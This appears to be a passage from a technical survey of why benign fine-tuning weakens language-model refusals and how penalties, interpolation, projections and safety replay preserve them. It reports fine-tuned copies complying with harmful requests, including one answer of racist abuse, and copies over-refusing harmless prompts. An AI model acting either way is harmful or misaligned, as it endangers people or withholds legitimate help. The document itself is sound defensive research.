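The main limitation for refusals is that the bound on the gap covers only the training inputs. The heating firm's data contain no burglary requests, so a copy could stay close to its linearised version on boiler enquiries but differ from it on burglary requests. The bound on distance is more useful here because it limits how far the weights move. For any prompt, the error of the linear approximation is at most half the squared distance times the maximum rate at which that prompt's gradient can change.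 To use this, a developer would have to measure that rate on harmful requests. RoBERTa can't be used for this because it doesn't refuse requests.

### How curvature can turn training toward refusals

Springer and colleagues argue that if the shared model's refusals depend on a few safety-sensitive directions, training will drift toward those directions even when the first update misses all of them.

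They begin with the case in which it wouldn't. If an update of length ℓ pointed in a random direction among n weights, the expected harm would be

ℓ² × (sum of the curvatures) ÷ 2n,

where harm means the average fall in the log-probability of proper refusals. With eight billion weights, 64 sensitive directions of curvature 100 and an update of length 0.1, this comes to about four billionths, compared with 0.5 for the same update along one of the sensitive directions. Actual losses are far larger than chance overlap would produce.

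The simplest explanation is direct overlap. If the fine-tuning gradient g has a component along a sensitive direction, the weights move along that direction in proportion to the training time t. Harm grows with the square of the displacement, and therefore as t². Springer and colleagues focus on a less obvious case, which they define by three conditions. First, nearly all the curvature for refusals lies in a few directions. Second, the first gradient has almost no component along them. The third condition, "curvature coupling", is that Hg has a substantial component along these directions, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss.

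To see why Hg matters, follow the path for a short time. At first the weights move by −tg. This movement changes the gradient itself by −tHg, so later steps push the weights by an extra amount in the direction of Hg. Adding up these pushes gives

θ(t) − θ₀ ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg.

The first term does not affect refusals, because of the second condition. The second term moves the weights along the sensitive directions by an amount proportional to t². Harm scales with the square of this displacement, so it is proportional to t⁴.

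An example with two weights makes the turn visible. Let a be the change in a task weight and b the change in a safety weight, both zero at the start. The user has two examples with inputs (2, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and on each the shared model's output is 1 below the target. The loss is

L(a, b) = ½(2a + 0.5b − 1)² + ½(a − 0.5b − 1)².

At the start, the first example pulls b up and the second pulls it down equally, so the gradient has no safety component. But the model fits the first example sooner because its input is larger. The first example's pull then weakens, and the second pulls b down. The table assumes gradient descent with very small steps and a curvature of 100 along b for refusals.

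| Training time t | Training loss | Change in safety weight | Harm to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.70 | −0.0011 | 0.00006 |
| 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.0042 | 0.0009 |
| 0.16 | 0.28 | −0.0146 | 0.011 |
| 0.32 | 0.13 | −0.0454 | 0.10 |

A pure fourth-power law would multiply the harm by 16 each time t doubles. Here the factors are about 14, 12 and 10, because the law is exact only in the limit of very short training. If training continues until both examples fit perfectly, b ends at −0.67. At t = 0.32 the loss has fallen by seven-eighths, but b has moved only 7% of the way to its final value, so stopping early would preserve most of the safety weight.

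The model in this example is linear in its weights, which shows that curvature coupling can come from the loss alone when several examples compete. Curvature coupling therefore isn't evidence against the linear account. In a linear model, b can move only if some training input overlaps with it, as both training inputs do here. A deep network adds another source of drift because its gradients change as the weights move, so data that doesn't overlap with b at the start can come to overlap with it during training.

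Springer and colleagues conclude from this that a developer who identifies the sensitive directions once and checks that the first update avoids them is only temporarily protected. The developer has to repeat the check as training proceeds, and in a deep network the sensitive directions may have rotated since they were identified.

### How strong the case for t⁴ is

The theorem describes gradient descent with infinitely small steps and a shared model whose refusals were exactly right before fine-tuning. Even then, it gives only a lower bound, which holds for a short, unspecified initial period. If the first gradient overlaps slightly with refusal, the effect of that overlap dominates at first, and the t² drift takes over later. If the sensitive directions rotate during training, the rotation adds another term of order t², which the coupling must be strong enough to outweigh.

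The proof also has a gap. Its lower bound on harm is the quadratic formula, which gives the t⁴ term, minus an error that grows with the cube of the distance the weights move. That distance is proportional to t, so the error is of order t³. For short times t³ is larger than t⁴, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. A more careful argument could probably recover the fourth power, because harm can't be negative when the shared model starts out exactly right. But it would have to account for the curvature in how refusals change as the weights move along the task direction. The effect of this curvature is of order t², like the drift, and could either add to the drift or cancel it.

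Springer and colleagues offer the t⁴ law as an explanation of why refusals seem to collapse suddenly, within a few updates. But t⁴ growth starts slowly. At small t it is far below the t² growth from direct overlap, so direct overlap causes damage sooner. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the rise in harmful compliance came within ten updates, which fits direct overlap at least as well. In the Qwen3-8B run in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, safety fell slowly and then steeply, which looks more like the curved path. Neither experiment is a clean test, because both used practical optimisers and ran well beyond the initial period.

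Springer and colleagues tested whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions and whether overlap with those directions predicts harm, but they didn't test the fourth power either. They estimated the Fisher information matrix from 100 safe answers, after compressing each block of weights to 4,096 numbers, and found that a few directions dominated. Some concentration was inevitable, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 directions with any curvature. Guo and colleagues' comparison of refusals with science questions is more informative.

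Springer and colleagues measured overlap by putting each copy's total weight change into the quadratic formula. Under full fine-tuning, the score was higher for datasets of bad medical or financial advice, which did weaken refusals, than for ordinary data. But it didn't flag 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had picked out as especially damaging, even though these raised the Llama copy's harmfulness to 3.70 on a 1-to-5 scale, against 1.76 for random Alpaca examples. Under LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which make the original matrix less relevant. But the quadratic formula depends only on the change in the weights, however training produced it. Its failure under LoRA suggests that the changes were too large for a local approximation, or that the compressed matrix was too noisy. They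 did not measure the coupling itself, which would have required too much computation.

They conclude that alignment is inevitably lost under their three conditions. A given benign dataset may or may not meet those conditions, and their results vary a good deal. The table gives average harmfulness on AdvBench, where 1 is harmless.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
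|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 GSM8K math problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

Two of the Llama copies trained with LoRA scored slightly lower for harmfulness than the original, although Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased it. Harmfulness rose much more in the Qwen copies, perhaps partly because their learning rate was twice as high. In the larger experiment by Cao and colleagues, harmful compliance rose by less than ten points in 54 of 138 benign copies.

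These copies don't refute the theorem. It measures harm in log-probability, so a drop in refusal probability from 0.95 to 0.949 counts as a loss even if no answer changes, and AdvBench can miss real losses. But if "inevitable" harm includes changes that small, the theorem is of little use to a user. To make a useful prediction, we would need to know how strong the coupling is for a particular dataset and how long the user intends to train.

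### Nonlinear networks with exact solutions

A few networks are nonlinear in their weights but simple enough to solve, so one can compare them directly with the regression example. Shachaf and colleagues did this for networks made of several linear layers. Ordinary regression leaves alone the part of the weights that the data don't use. With D layers, fine-tuning multiplies that part by

(‖copy‖ ÷ ‖shared model‖)^((D−1)/D),

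where the bars denote the length of the combined weights of all the layers. The result assumes that training fits the new data exactly and that the weights were close to zero before pretraining.

If the shared model starts with weights (1, 1) and trains on one example with input (1, 0) and target 3, safety rises to 1.54 with two layers instead of staying at 1, and it approaches 3 as the number of layers grows. With a target of 0.5, safety falls to 0.83 with two layers and approaches 0.5 with many. The later layers process every input, so when training scales them up or down for boilers, it does the same for burglary. Depth alone therefore removes the first view's strongest guarantee, that training can't affect directions absent from the data.

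Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, study networks with no shared layers. Each input feature i has its own pair of weights, and its coefficient in the output is their product, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. When the two weights in a pair are about equal in size, gradient descent changes the coefficient at the rate

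dβᵢ/dt ≈ −2|βᵢ| × ∂L/∂βᵢ.

The network therefore learns a feature quickly when its coefficient is large and hardly at all when its coefficient is near zero. The kernel changes during training because each feature's learning speed changes with its coefficient.

The table compares this network, with balanced pairs, to ordinary regression on a single example with input (1, 0.5). As before, the second coefficient represents safety.

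| Shared coefficients | Target | After regression | After training the diagonal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | (2.2, 1.6) | (2.25, 1.5) |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | (0.2, 0.6) | (0.25, 0.5) |
| (0.01, 1) | 3 | (2.00, 2.00) | (0.29, 5.41) |

The linear account is a good approximation in the first two rows, even though the outputs change by as much as 1.5, but it fails badly in the last row. There, the task feature is nearly absent from the shared model, so the network fits the example by enlarging the safety feature, which is already present. If chat models behave similarly, fine-tuning on a new task could greatly change a prominent feature that refusals rely on, simply because that feature helps fit the task.

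Declèves and colleagues describe this preference as an implicit penalty. In the limit where each pair is perfectly balanced, introducing a feature that the shared model doesn't use adds a penalty of |βⱼ|. An inherited feature incurs no penalty at any size if it keeps its sign, and a penalty of 2|βᵢ| if its sign reverses. Ordinary shrinkage pulls every weight back toward its old value, whereas training here preserves which features the model uses and their signs but, at leading order, not their strength. A refusal feature could therefore shrink almost to zero without any penalty.

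The same preference makes learning from few examples easier. Suppose that s of d possible features matter for the new task, and that m of those are missing from the shared model or have the wrong sign. Suppose too that the model has f₀ inherited features that the task doesn't need. With noise-free data, and up to a constant factor, the network finds the right coefficients from about

s + f₀ + m log d

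examples. With 10,000 features, of which 100 matter, a shared model that lacks only five of them needs about 146 examples on this formula. A model that starts with none needs about 1,021.

With noisy data, training has to stop early. Declèves and colleagues prove that, given somewhat more examples and a strong enough signal, the network recovers every missing useful feature before it adds any new useless one. They also give a stopping rule that a user could compute. Inherited features that the task doesn't need may remain when training stops, because removing them doesn't lower the implicit penalty.

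These leftovers are errors for the user, but they could include what the developer's safety training added. A boiler enquiry never calls for a refusal, so the heating firm's task doesn't need the features behind refusals. In the noise-free case, enough examples remove such features completely, because the theorem assumes that inputs vary at random in every feature, so any useless coefficient produces errors. Boiler enquiries vary much less than that. A refusal feature that they never activate would survive in this network however long the firm trained, because each feature has its own weights. In a language model, features share layers, so training on boiler enquiries could change a refusal feature even if they never activate it.

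## Can a pull toward the shared model keep safety without losing the task?

Ordinary training does nothing to protect the copy's refusals, so the heating firm has to add something that does. It could penalise movement away from the shared model's weights or answers, block movement in directions it judges unsafe, or mix safety examples in with the boiler enquiries. Most of these additions reduce harmful compliance, but it is harder to tell how much worse they make the copy at its task.

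### Keeping the weights close

Penalising a language model's distance from its starting weights preserves old behaviour, but the model learns the new task noticeably less well. Chen and colleagues trained the pretrained Llama-2-7B on Orca instructions, as a stand-in for safety training, and then fine-tuned it on other datasets with the penalty λ‖θ − θ₀‖². Stronger penalties kept the loss on Orca lower, but these copies learned less of the new data than copies trained without a penalty and with Orca examples mixed in. Because Orca consists of ordinary instructions, the experiment measures how well a general answering style survives and doesn't test refusals.

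Chen and colleagues also derive bounds for this case. If the copy must stay within a distance r of the shared model, and the old loss changes by at most S per unit of distance, the old loss can rise by at most Sr. For the new task, they give a guaranteed fall in loss of at least G²/(2M), where G is the length of the first gradient and M is an upper limit on the curvature. This second bound can't hold when r is very small, because the copy can barely change. It relies on a step of length G/M, so r must be at least that large. For a smaller r, the guaranteed fall is rG − Mr²/2. With G = 1 and M = 10, the guaranteed fall is 0.05 if r is at least 0.1, but only 0.018 if r is 0.02.

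The reason for the trade-off is easier to see with two weights. Let a and b be the changes in the two weights. The task loss on the user's one example is ½(a − 1)², which starts at 0.5 and reaches zero at a = 1. Refusals depend on the sum of the weights, and the harm to refusals is (a + b)². Adding a plain penalty of (λ/2)(a² + b²) to the task loss gives a = 1/(1 + λ) and leaves b at zero.

| Penalty | Change in weights (a, b) | Task loss removed | Harm to refusals |
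|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 100% | 1 |
| Plain, λ = 0.25 | (0.8, 0) | 96% | 0.64 |
| Plain, λ = 1 | (0.5, 0) | 75% | 0.25 |
| Plain, λ = 4 | (0.2, 0) | 36% | 0.04 |
| Aimed at the sum | (0.91, −0.90) | 99% | 0.00002 |

Raising λ lowers both the harm and the task gain, but the first small pull removes 36% of the harm and only 4% of the gain. The last row uses a penalty of 5(a + b)² plus a very weak plain pull of 0.025(a² + b²). With this penalty, the second weight falls by almost as much as the first rises, so their sum hardly changes. This copy ends 1.28 from the shared model, further away than the copy with no penalty, yet it keeps almost all of its refusals.

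Elastic weight consolidation is an attempt to aim the penalty in this way. It minimises

L(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²,

where θᵢ⁰ is the shared model's value for weight i and Fᵢ is that weight's Fisher information on safety examples. It uses one number per weight because the full matrix for eight billion weights would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. The simplification can lose the aim altogether. In the example, every entry of the full matrix is 2, so both weights get the same Fᵢ, and the method becomes a plain distance penalty with the same poor trade-off.

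A second problem is that confident refusals weaken the penalty, which is weighted by the Fisher information. This is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of refusing, so it shrinks as p approaches 1. If safety training raises p from 0.95 to 0.999, the penalty becomes about 48 times weaker at the same λ. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) applies a Fisher-weighted penalty only to the part of the LoRA correction it classes as critical to alignment, and regularises the task part separately.

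Interpolation needs no penalty at all. After ordinary fine-tuning, the user mixes the two sets of weights:

θ = (1 − w)θ_shared + wθ_copy.

In the two-weight example, this gives the same results as the plain penalty, with w in place of a. Halfway between the models, the copy has 75% of the task gain and 25% of the harm. The same arithmetic applies wherever both losses are roughly quadratic, because harm grows as w² and the remaining task loss shrinks as (1 − w)².

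*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested interpolation on three chat models and four benign tasks, with three seeds each. Training used LoRA on up to 9,000 examples per task, and the interpolation weight w was chosen by the task score on validation data. The largest effect was in Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on doctors' replies to patients, where merging cut harmful compliance on Qi and colleagues' 330 requests from 38.9% to 4.1%. Similarity to the reference replies barely changed, from 0.571 to 0.574. For the reasoning task, merging raised accuracy from 67.8% to 69.2% and lowered harmful compliance from 12.4% to 6.4%. The original model complied with 1.2% of the requests, so merging reversed about half of the increase caused by fine-tuning.

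The better task scores after merging fit the first view, that a pull toward the shared model reduces variance. Farn and colleagues also tried weight decay, which looked far less effective. With LoRA, weight decay pulls the correction toward zero, and so pulls the copy toward the shared model, which should make it a fair comparison with merging. But at their learning rate, even the strongest setting could shrink each factor of the correction by only about 2.5% in 500 updates. We can therefore learn little from this comparison about stronger pulls during training.

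### Keeping the answers close

A penalty can instead act on the model's output probabilities and leave the weights free to move. The usual choice is the KL divergence between the shared model and the copy, averaged over a set of prompts. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) computes it on safety prompts:

L_task(θ) + λ × average of KL(p_shared‖p_copy) over safety prompts.

Springer and colleagues' theorem implies that the choice of prompts matters a great deal. If the heating firm computed the penalty on its own customers' messages, the penalty would rise as the copy adopted the house style, which is the whole purpose of training. It wouldn't rise if the copy changed how it answers burglars. If the firm computed the penalty on harmful requests instead, it would rise as the copy stopped refusing them, and adopting the house style wouldn't directly add to it.

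*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* also argues that the divergence carries more information than a stock refusal because it covers every possible next token. Training on fixed refusals keeps pushing the probability of refusing toward 1, whereas the divergence penalty stops pushing once the copy matches the shared model. If the prompts include harmless requests that look dangerous, the penalty also preserves the shared model's tendency to answer them.

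Qi and colleagues (2024) took a cheaper route that uses only the user's own data. They limited how far each token's probability could drift, with a tight limit on the first five tokens of an answer and a loose one after that. The loss for one answer is

−Σ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log[p_copy(yₜ) / p_shared(yₜ)]),

where σ is the logistic function and βₜ sets the strength of the limit at token t. They used β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The effect is to multiply each token's ordinary gradient by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks as the copy makes the token more probable. For a token whose probability has risen from 0.05 to 0.5, the factor is 0.02 at β = 2 and 0.89 at β = 0.1. Training on the opening words thus nearly stops, while the rest of the answer goes on changing.

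When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on dialogue summaries, the limit reduced harmful compliance from 23.4% to 3.2% and the summary score from 51.7 to 50.1. For database queries, harmful compliance fell from 15.4% to 3.2% with almost no loss on the task. For math, harmful compliance was only 3.3% after plain training, so the limit had little safety to preserve, and it lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%, more than a quarter of what fine-tuning had gained. Raising the learning rate gradually had protected the summary and database models about as well without the limit, so it is probably worth trying first.

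### Blocking unsafe directions

A penalty on the direction that makes harmful answers more likely can slow the task only slightly, even when the task pushes strongly along that direction. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca and compared the harmful direction with the one that improves the task. In many layers the cosine between them was above 0.3, far higher than the 0.0002 or so typical of two random directions in a matrix with 16.8 million entries. At a cosine of 0.3, removing the harmful component from the gradient slows first-order progress on the task by only 0.3², or 9%.

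Their own method perturbs the hidden states along safety-sensitive directions while the model trains on the task, which steers the weight updates away from harm. Averaged over three models, the rate of harmful answers was 32.5% in the shared models, 37.4% after plain fine-tuning, 26.2% with safety examples added, and 23.1% with their method.

Other methods fix the directions before training. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, subtract the weights of the pretrained model from those of the chat model, layer by layer. They treat the difference, V, as the direction of alignment. After ordinary LoRA training, they multiply each layer's update ΔW by

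C = VVᵀ/‖V‖,

and compare the result with the original update. If the cosine between the two is below a chosen threshold, they keep the multiplied version. About 11% of layers needed this in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each C takes under a hundredth of a second to compute, and the method needs no data, though it does need the pretrained weights.

C is a shortcut for the exact projection V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, but the two can behave very differently. If V is square and invertible, as the difference between two trained matrices generally is, the exact projection is the identity and leaves the update unchanged. C, however, rescales the update. For example, if V has an overall size of 5, spread evenly over 4,096 directions, multiplying by C shrinks the update to about a thousandth of its length, which nearly returns that layer to the shared model.

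*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) independently tested Safe LoRA on a fully fine-tuned copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the results fit that reading. Harmful compliance fell from 28.5% to zero, but math accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.6%, about what other researchers measured for the model before any fine-tuning. A different threshold would have produced a different trade-off between safety and accuracy.

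Wu, Lu and colleagues' own method, IRR, is more selective. It resets a weight to its shared value only if the weight moved against the safety direction and has high Fisher information for refusals. It then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. IRR kept math accuracy at 42.9%, with harmful compliance at 0.6%. After training on code, IRR again preserved the task score (19.0% before and after), while Safe LoRA cut it to 11.9%.

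Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, apply a similar idea during training. They split each update into a part along the alignment direction and a part at right angles to it, and penalise the second:

L_task + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²,

where C is now the exact projection. They report that small steps at right angles to the alignment direction quickly damage safety, while the model tolerates much larger steps along it. But almost everything lies at right angles to any one direction in so large a space. By their own measurements, a random update has a cosine of 0.0085 with the alignment direction, so 99.99% of its squared length falls in the penalised part. If C stands for that one direction, AsFT is nearly a plain distance penalty. If it stands for the exact matrix projection and the difference is invertible, the penalty vanishes. Good results from AsFT may therefore be evidence for keeping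 the weights close, more than for the chosen direction.

The results on clean data are hard to interpret because AsFT had little room to improve on plain fine-tuning. After training on 1,000 news-classification examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful compliance was only 2.4% with plain fine-tuning and 1.6% with AsFT. Most of Yang and colleagues' experiments mix harmful examples into the training data, and AsFT's gains there are much larger. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that internal states can still drift when only the weights are constrained, so it constrains both. A fixed direction may also become outdated, because the sensitive directions may rotate during training.

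### Mixing in safety examples

Replay is the most direct approach, since it puts refusals back into the training loss. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions. Without the safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions they read. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000, or about 2% to 5% of the mixture, reduced it substantially. General ability didn't suffer. Accuracy on BoolQ, for example, was 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

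These were pretrained models without safety training, so the experiment shows how few examples can teach refusal. The number needed to preserve it may be different. Safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I...?") protected less well against harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") than examples phrased as instructions did.

The table compares interventions on benign data. In each pair of numbers, the first is for plain fine-tuning and the second is for the protected copy.

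| Intervention | Model and task | Harmful compliance | Task score | Extra data or weights | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on first tokens | Llama-2-7B-Chat, summaries | 23.4% → 3.2% | 51.7 → 50.1 | None | Shared model's probabilities for the training answers |
| Interpolation | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, medical replies | 38.9% → 4.1% | 0.571 → 0.574 | None | One merge and test per value of w |
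| Safe LoRA | Llama-2-7B-Chat, math | 28.5% → 0% | 43.1 → 22.6 | An unaligned version of the model | A matrix product per layer |
| IRR | Llama-2-7B-Chat, math | 28.5% → 0.6% | 43.1 → 42.9 | The same, plus safety examples | Fisher and curvature estimates |
| AsFT | Llama-2-7B-Chat, news topics | 2.4% → 1.6% | 82.9 → 83.0 | Pretrained weights | A projection at each update |
| Safety replay | Llama-2-7B-Chat, news topics | 2.4% → 1.6% | 82.9 → 83.9 | Safety examples | Slightly longer training |

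The experiments use different tasks, harmful requests and judges, so changes within a row are more informative than differences between rows. But Safe LoRA and IRR were tested in the same setting, as were AsFT and replay. Replay matched AsFT on safety and did slightly better on the task.

### What the trade-off theorem says

Replay is also the other case that Chen and colleagues analyse. The original safety data are usually secret, so the user adds a substitute, or proxy, safety set and minimises

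(loss on the task) + λ × (loss on the proxy safety set).

The gap between the fine-tuned copy's loss on the original safety data and the best possible loss has an upper bound with two parts. One part shrinks as 1/λ, where λ is the weight on the proxy data, and the other depends on how much the proxy's prompts and answers differ from the originals. Raising λ reduces only the first part, so the guarantee for the original behaviour stays loose when the proxy is poor.

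In the experiments, Orca again stood in for the original safety data. Two candidate proxies used the same Alpaca prompts, but GPT-4 wrote the answers in one and an older model wrote them in the other. The proxy with GPT-4's answers preserved the Orca behaviour better at every λ above zero. GPT-4 had also written Orca's answers.

The bound on the cost to the task is

λ × Σ (share of the proxy set on prompt x) × KL(safety answers to x‖task answers to x),

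summed over the prompts that occur in both sets. If a tenth of the proxy set overlaps with the task data, the divergence on those prompts is 2 and λ is 0.5, the cost is at most 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. The two kinds of similarity thus pull in opposite directions. A proxy should resemble the original safety data, but the task data should have little in common with the proxy. Fine-tuning on code changes, which share little with Orca, left a smaller shortfall on the task than fine-tuning on Alpaca did.

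For the heating firm, the two sets probably share no prompts, so the bound implies that replay causes no loss at any λ. This assumes that the model can give every prompt its own ideal answer and that training finds the weights to do so, which real training doesn't guarantee. Both theorems also give only upper limits on the losses, so they don't prove that a copy must lose anything, although Chen and colleagues describe the trade-off as fundamental.

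### Safety as an earlier task

*Unforgotten Safety* has the fullest comparison of these approaches on benign data. Alssum and colleagues borrow their methods from continual learning, which studies how to train a model on a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. They first trained the base LLaMA2-7B, a pretrained model, on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look dangerous. They then trained it on a user's task, which was either 5,000 math problems (GSM8K), 5,000 film reviews to classify as positive or negative (SST2), or 10,000 programming exercises. They used LoRA for three epochs in batches of five, or 3,000 updates for math and reviews and 6,000 for code.

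They compared plain fine-tuning with six methods. Two use no stored safety examples while the user's task is being learned. One is elastic weight consolidation. The other, Learning without Forgetting, penalises changes in the model's last hidden state h on the user's own prompts:

L_task + β × average of ‖h_copy(x) − h_shared(x)‖².

Three methods store safety examples, 250 for math and reviews and 500 for code. Dark Experience Replay (DER) also stores the shared model's raw output scores z for them, and penalises the copy for departing from those scores:

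L_task + λ × average of ‖f_copy(x) − z‖².

DER therefore combines replay with a pull on the answers to harmful requests. A-GEM uses its stored examples to check each update. It computes the task gradient g and the safety gradient s, and if g·s is negative, so that the step would raise the safety loss, it replaces g with

g − (g·s/‖s‖²)s.

A-GEM recomputes s throughout training, so it can follow a sensitive direction that rotates. Refresh Learning replays the examples themselves, and before each update it takes a small, noisy step that makes the model forget a little. MagMax merges models after training, keeping for each weight the change from whichever task changed it more.

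The table averages harmful compliance over AdvBench, DirectHarm4 and the 330 requests. The task score for code is the share of test programs that worked on the first attempt.

| Method | Math: harmful compliance | Math: accuracy | Reviews: harmful compliance | Reviews: accuracy | Code: harmful compliance | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
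| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

All three methods that use stored safety examples kept harmful compliance below 2%. Alssum and colleagues name DER the overall winner, partly because it held up better than A-GEM when they added harmful examples to the user's data. On benign data alone, A-GEM has at least as good a claim to be the best, because it matched plain fine-tuning on reviews and code and beat DER on all three task scores. The margins are small, though. On the math test, A-GEM led DER by three problems out of 500.

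Elastic weight consolidation barely protected safety on math, and on code it lost more than half of the task score. The penalty seems too weak for math and too strong for code, as one might expect from a method that measures sensitivity one weight at a time. Learning without Forgetting protected safety surprisingly well for a method that uses no harmful requests during fine-tuning. Keeping the hidden states steady on math problems apparently kept them steady on harmful requests too, but it reduced math accuracy more than any other method did.

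The size of DER's safety benefit here is partly due to the starting model. Plain training on math raised harmful compliance to 66.0%, whereas Qi and colleagues measured 3.3% after training Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same kind of problems. Meta's chat model had much more extensive safety training than the 10,000 supervised examples used here. A firm that fine-tunes a released chat model on such a task may therefore lose less safety and benefit less from DER.

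In math runs whose training data may have included some harmful examples, DER also cut harmful compliance from 83.7% to 7.1% in Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% in Gemma-2B. Math accuracy fell by 1.6 points in Mistral and rose by 2.2 in Gemma.

### Over-refusal, tuning and growing datasets

A copy can score well on all of these safety tests by refusing too much. When Bianchi and colleagues trained a model with 2,000 safety examples, it gave over-cautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about killing weeds. The heating firm would notice this problem because its customers ask how to kill a pilot light or bleed a radiator.

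Alssum and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests only in runs with 10% harmful training data. Models trained with DER refused 9% to 16% of these requests, compared with 1% to 3% for Learning without Forgetting and about 1% for plain fine-tuning. They don't report the rate for the model before fine-tuning, so DER may have preserved over-refusal that was already there. DER's stored prompts were all harmful, so an obvious thing to try is also storing some harmless prompts that look dangerous, along with the shared model's answers.

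Choosing the strength of the pull is a more practical difficulty. Farn and colleagues chose w by task score alone, because a user always has task data. This worked well for the medical copy of Llama-3 with ordinary interpolation, where the chosen copy complied with 4.1% of the harmful requests. With a variant that interpolates along an arc, the same rule gave a copy that complied with 24.3%, and its task score was only 0.005 higher. The arc and the straight line are nearly the same for two models this close together, so the rule had probably picked a larger w. A user could instead choose the strongest pull that keeps the task score within an acceptable margin of the best, but would still need to test the model on harmful requests to know whether that pull was strong enough.

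Protection may also weaken as the local dataset grows. In the regression example, the loss was a sum, so a fixed penalty mattered less with each new example. Most training software averages the loss instead, which keeps the balance between loss and penalty constant. Yang and colleagues saw no weakening between 500 and 2,500 examples. Harmful compliance stayed between 1.6% and 4.0%, even though a tenth of the examples were harmful. But the best λ for the task falls as the dataset grows, so a user who retunes λ for the task will tend to lower it.

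With replay, a fixed number of safety examples becomes a smaller share of the mixture as the task data grows. Alssum and colleagues cut DER's safety examples for math from 250 to 50, or 1% of the task data, and harmful compliance rose only from 2.3% to 3.5% (again with some harmful training data). Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into Alpaca, about 0.5% of the data, and this helped GPT-3.5 Turbo much less.

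These penalties apply only during training. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that a KL penalty suppresses the broad misbehaviour that models develop after training on narrow bad examples, but that a little further training without the penalty brings it back. Further training on benign data may do less damage. Still, a firm that updates its copy every year with new replies would be wise to apply the penalty each time, and to measure the distance from the original shared model instead of from last year's copy.

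## Does a refusal test show what was retained?

The evidence for all four views consists mostly of harmful compliance rates. Chance, the judge or the choice of requests can make these rates an inaccurate measure of how often the copy refuses. Even an accurate rate can miss a change in how the copy behaves when nobody asks it for anything harmful.

### Chance in the test and in the training

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues measured how much a safety score moves when nothing important has changed. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five random seeds for five epochs, saving a copy after every epoch. Including extra runs in which they trained Llama on its own answers, this produced 150 copies. They tested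 the copies on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, ten in each of 44 categories.

Training on the two datasets' own answers substantially raised compliance for both models, so the loss was not an accident of the seed, but its size was less certain. After four epochs on Dolly, two Llama copies that differed only in seed complied with 73% and 82% of the requests. Results also varied between repeated tests of a single copy when the model picked its words partly at random, as chat models normally do. For example, one Llama copy answered the same hateful request with a reproach the first time and with racist abuse the next. This variation was greater for fine-tuned copies than for the original models.

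Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their download links lead to the pretrained versions, which normally have no safety training. That would explain the high compliance, and it makes the study better evidence about noise than about lost safety. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's hosted service, compliance fell, probably because OpenAI adds its own safeguards. They ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be more useful than single runs of five models.

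A short calculation separates the two kinds of chance. Suppose a copy carries out 33 of the 330 requests that Qi and colleagues assembled, a rate of 10%. If those requests are a random sample of the harmful requests people might make, the standard error is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 330) = 0.0165,

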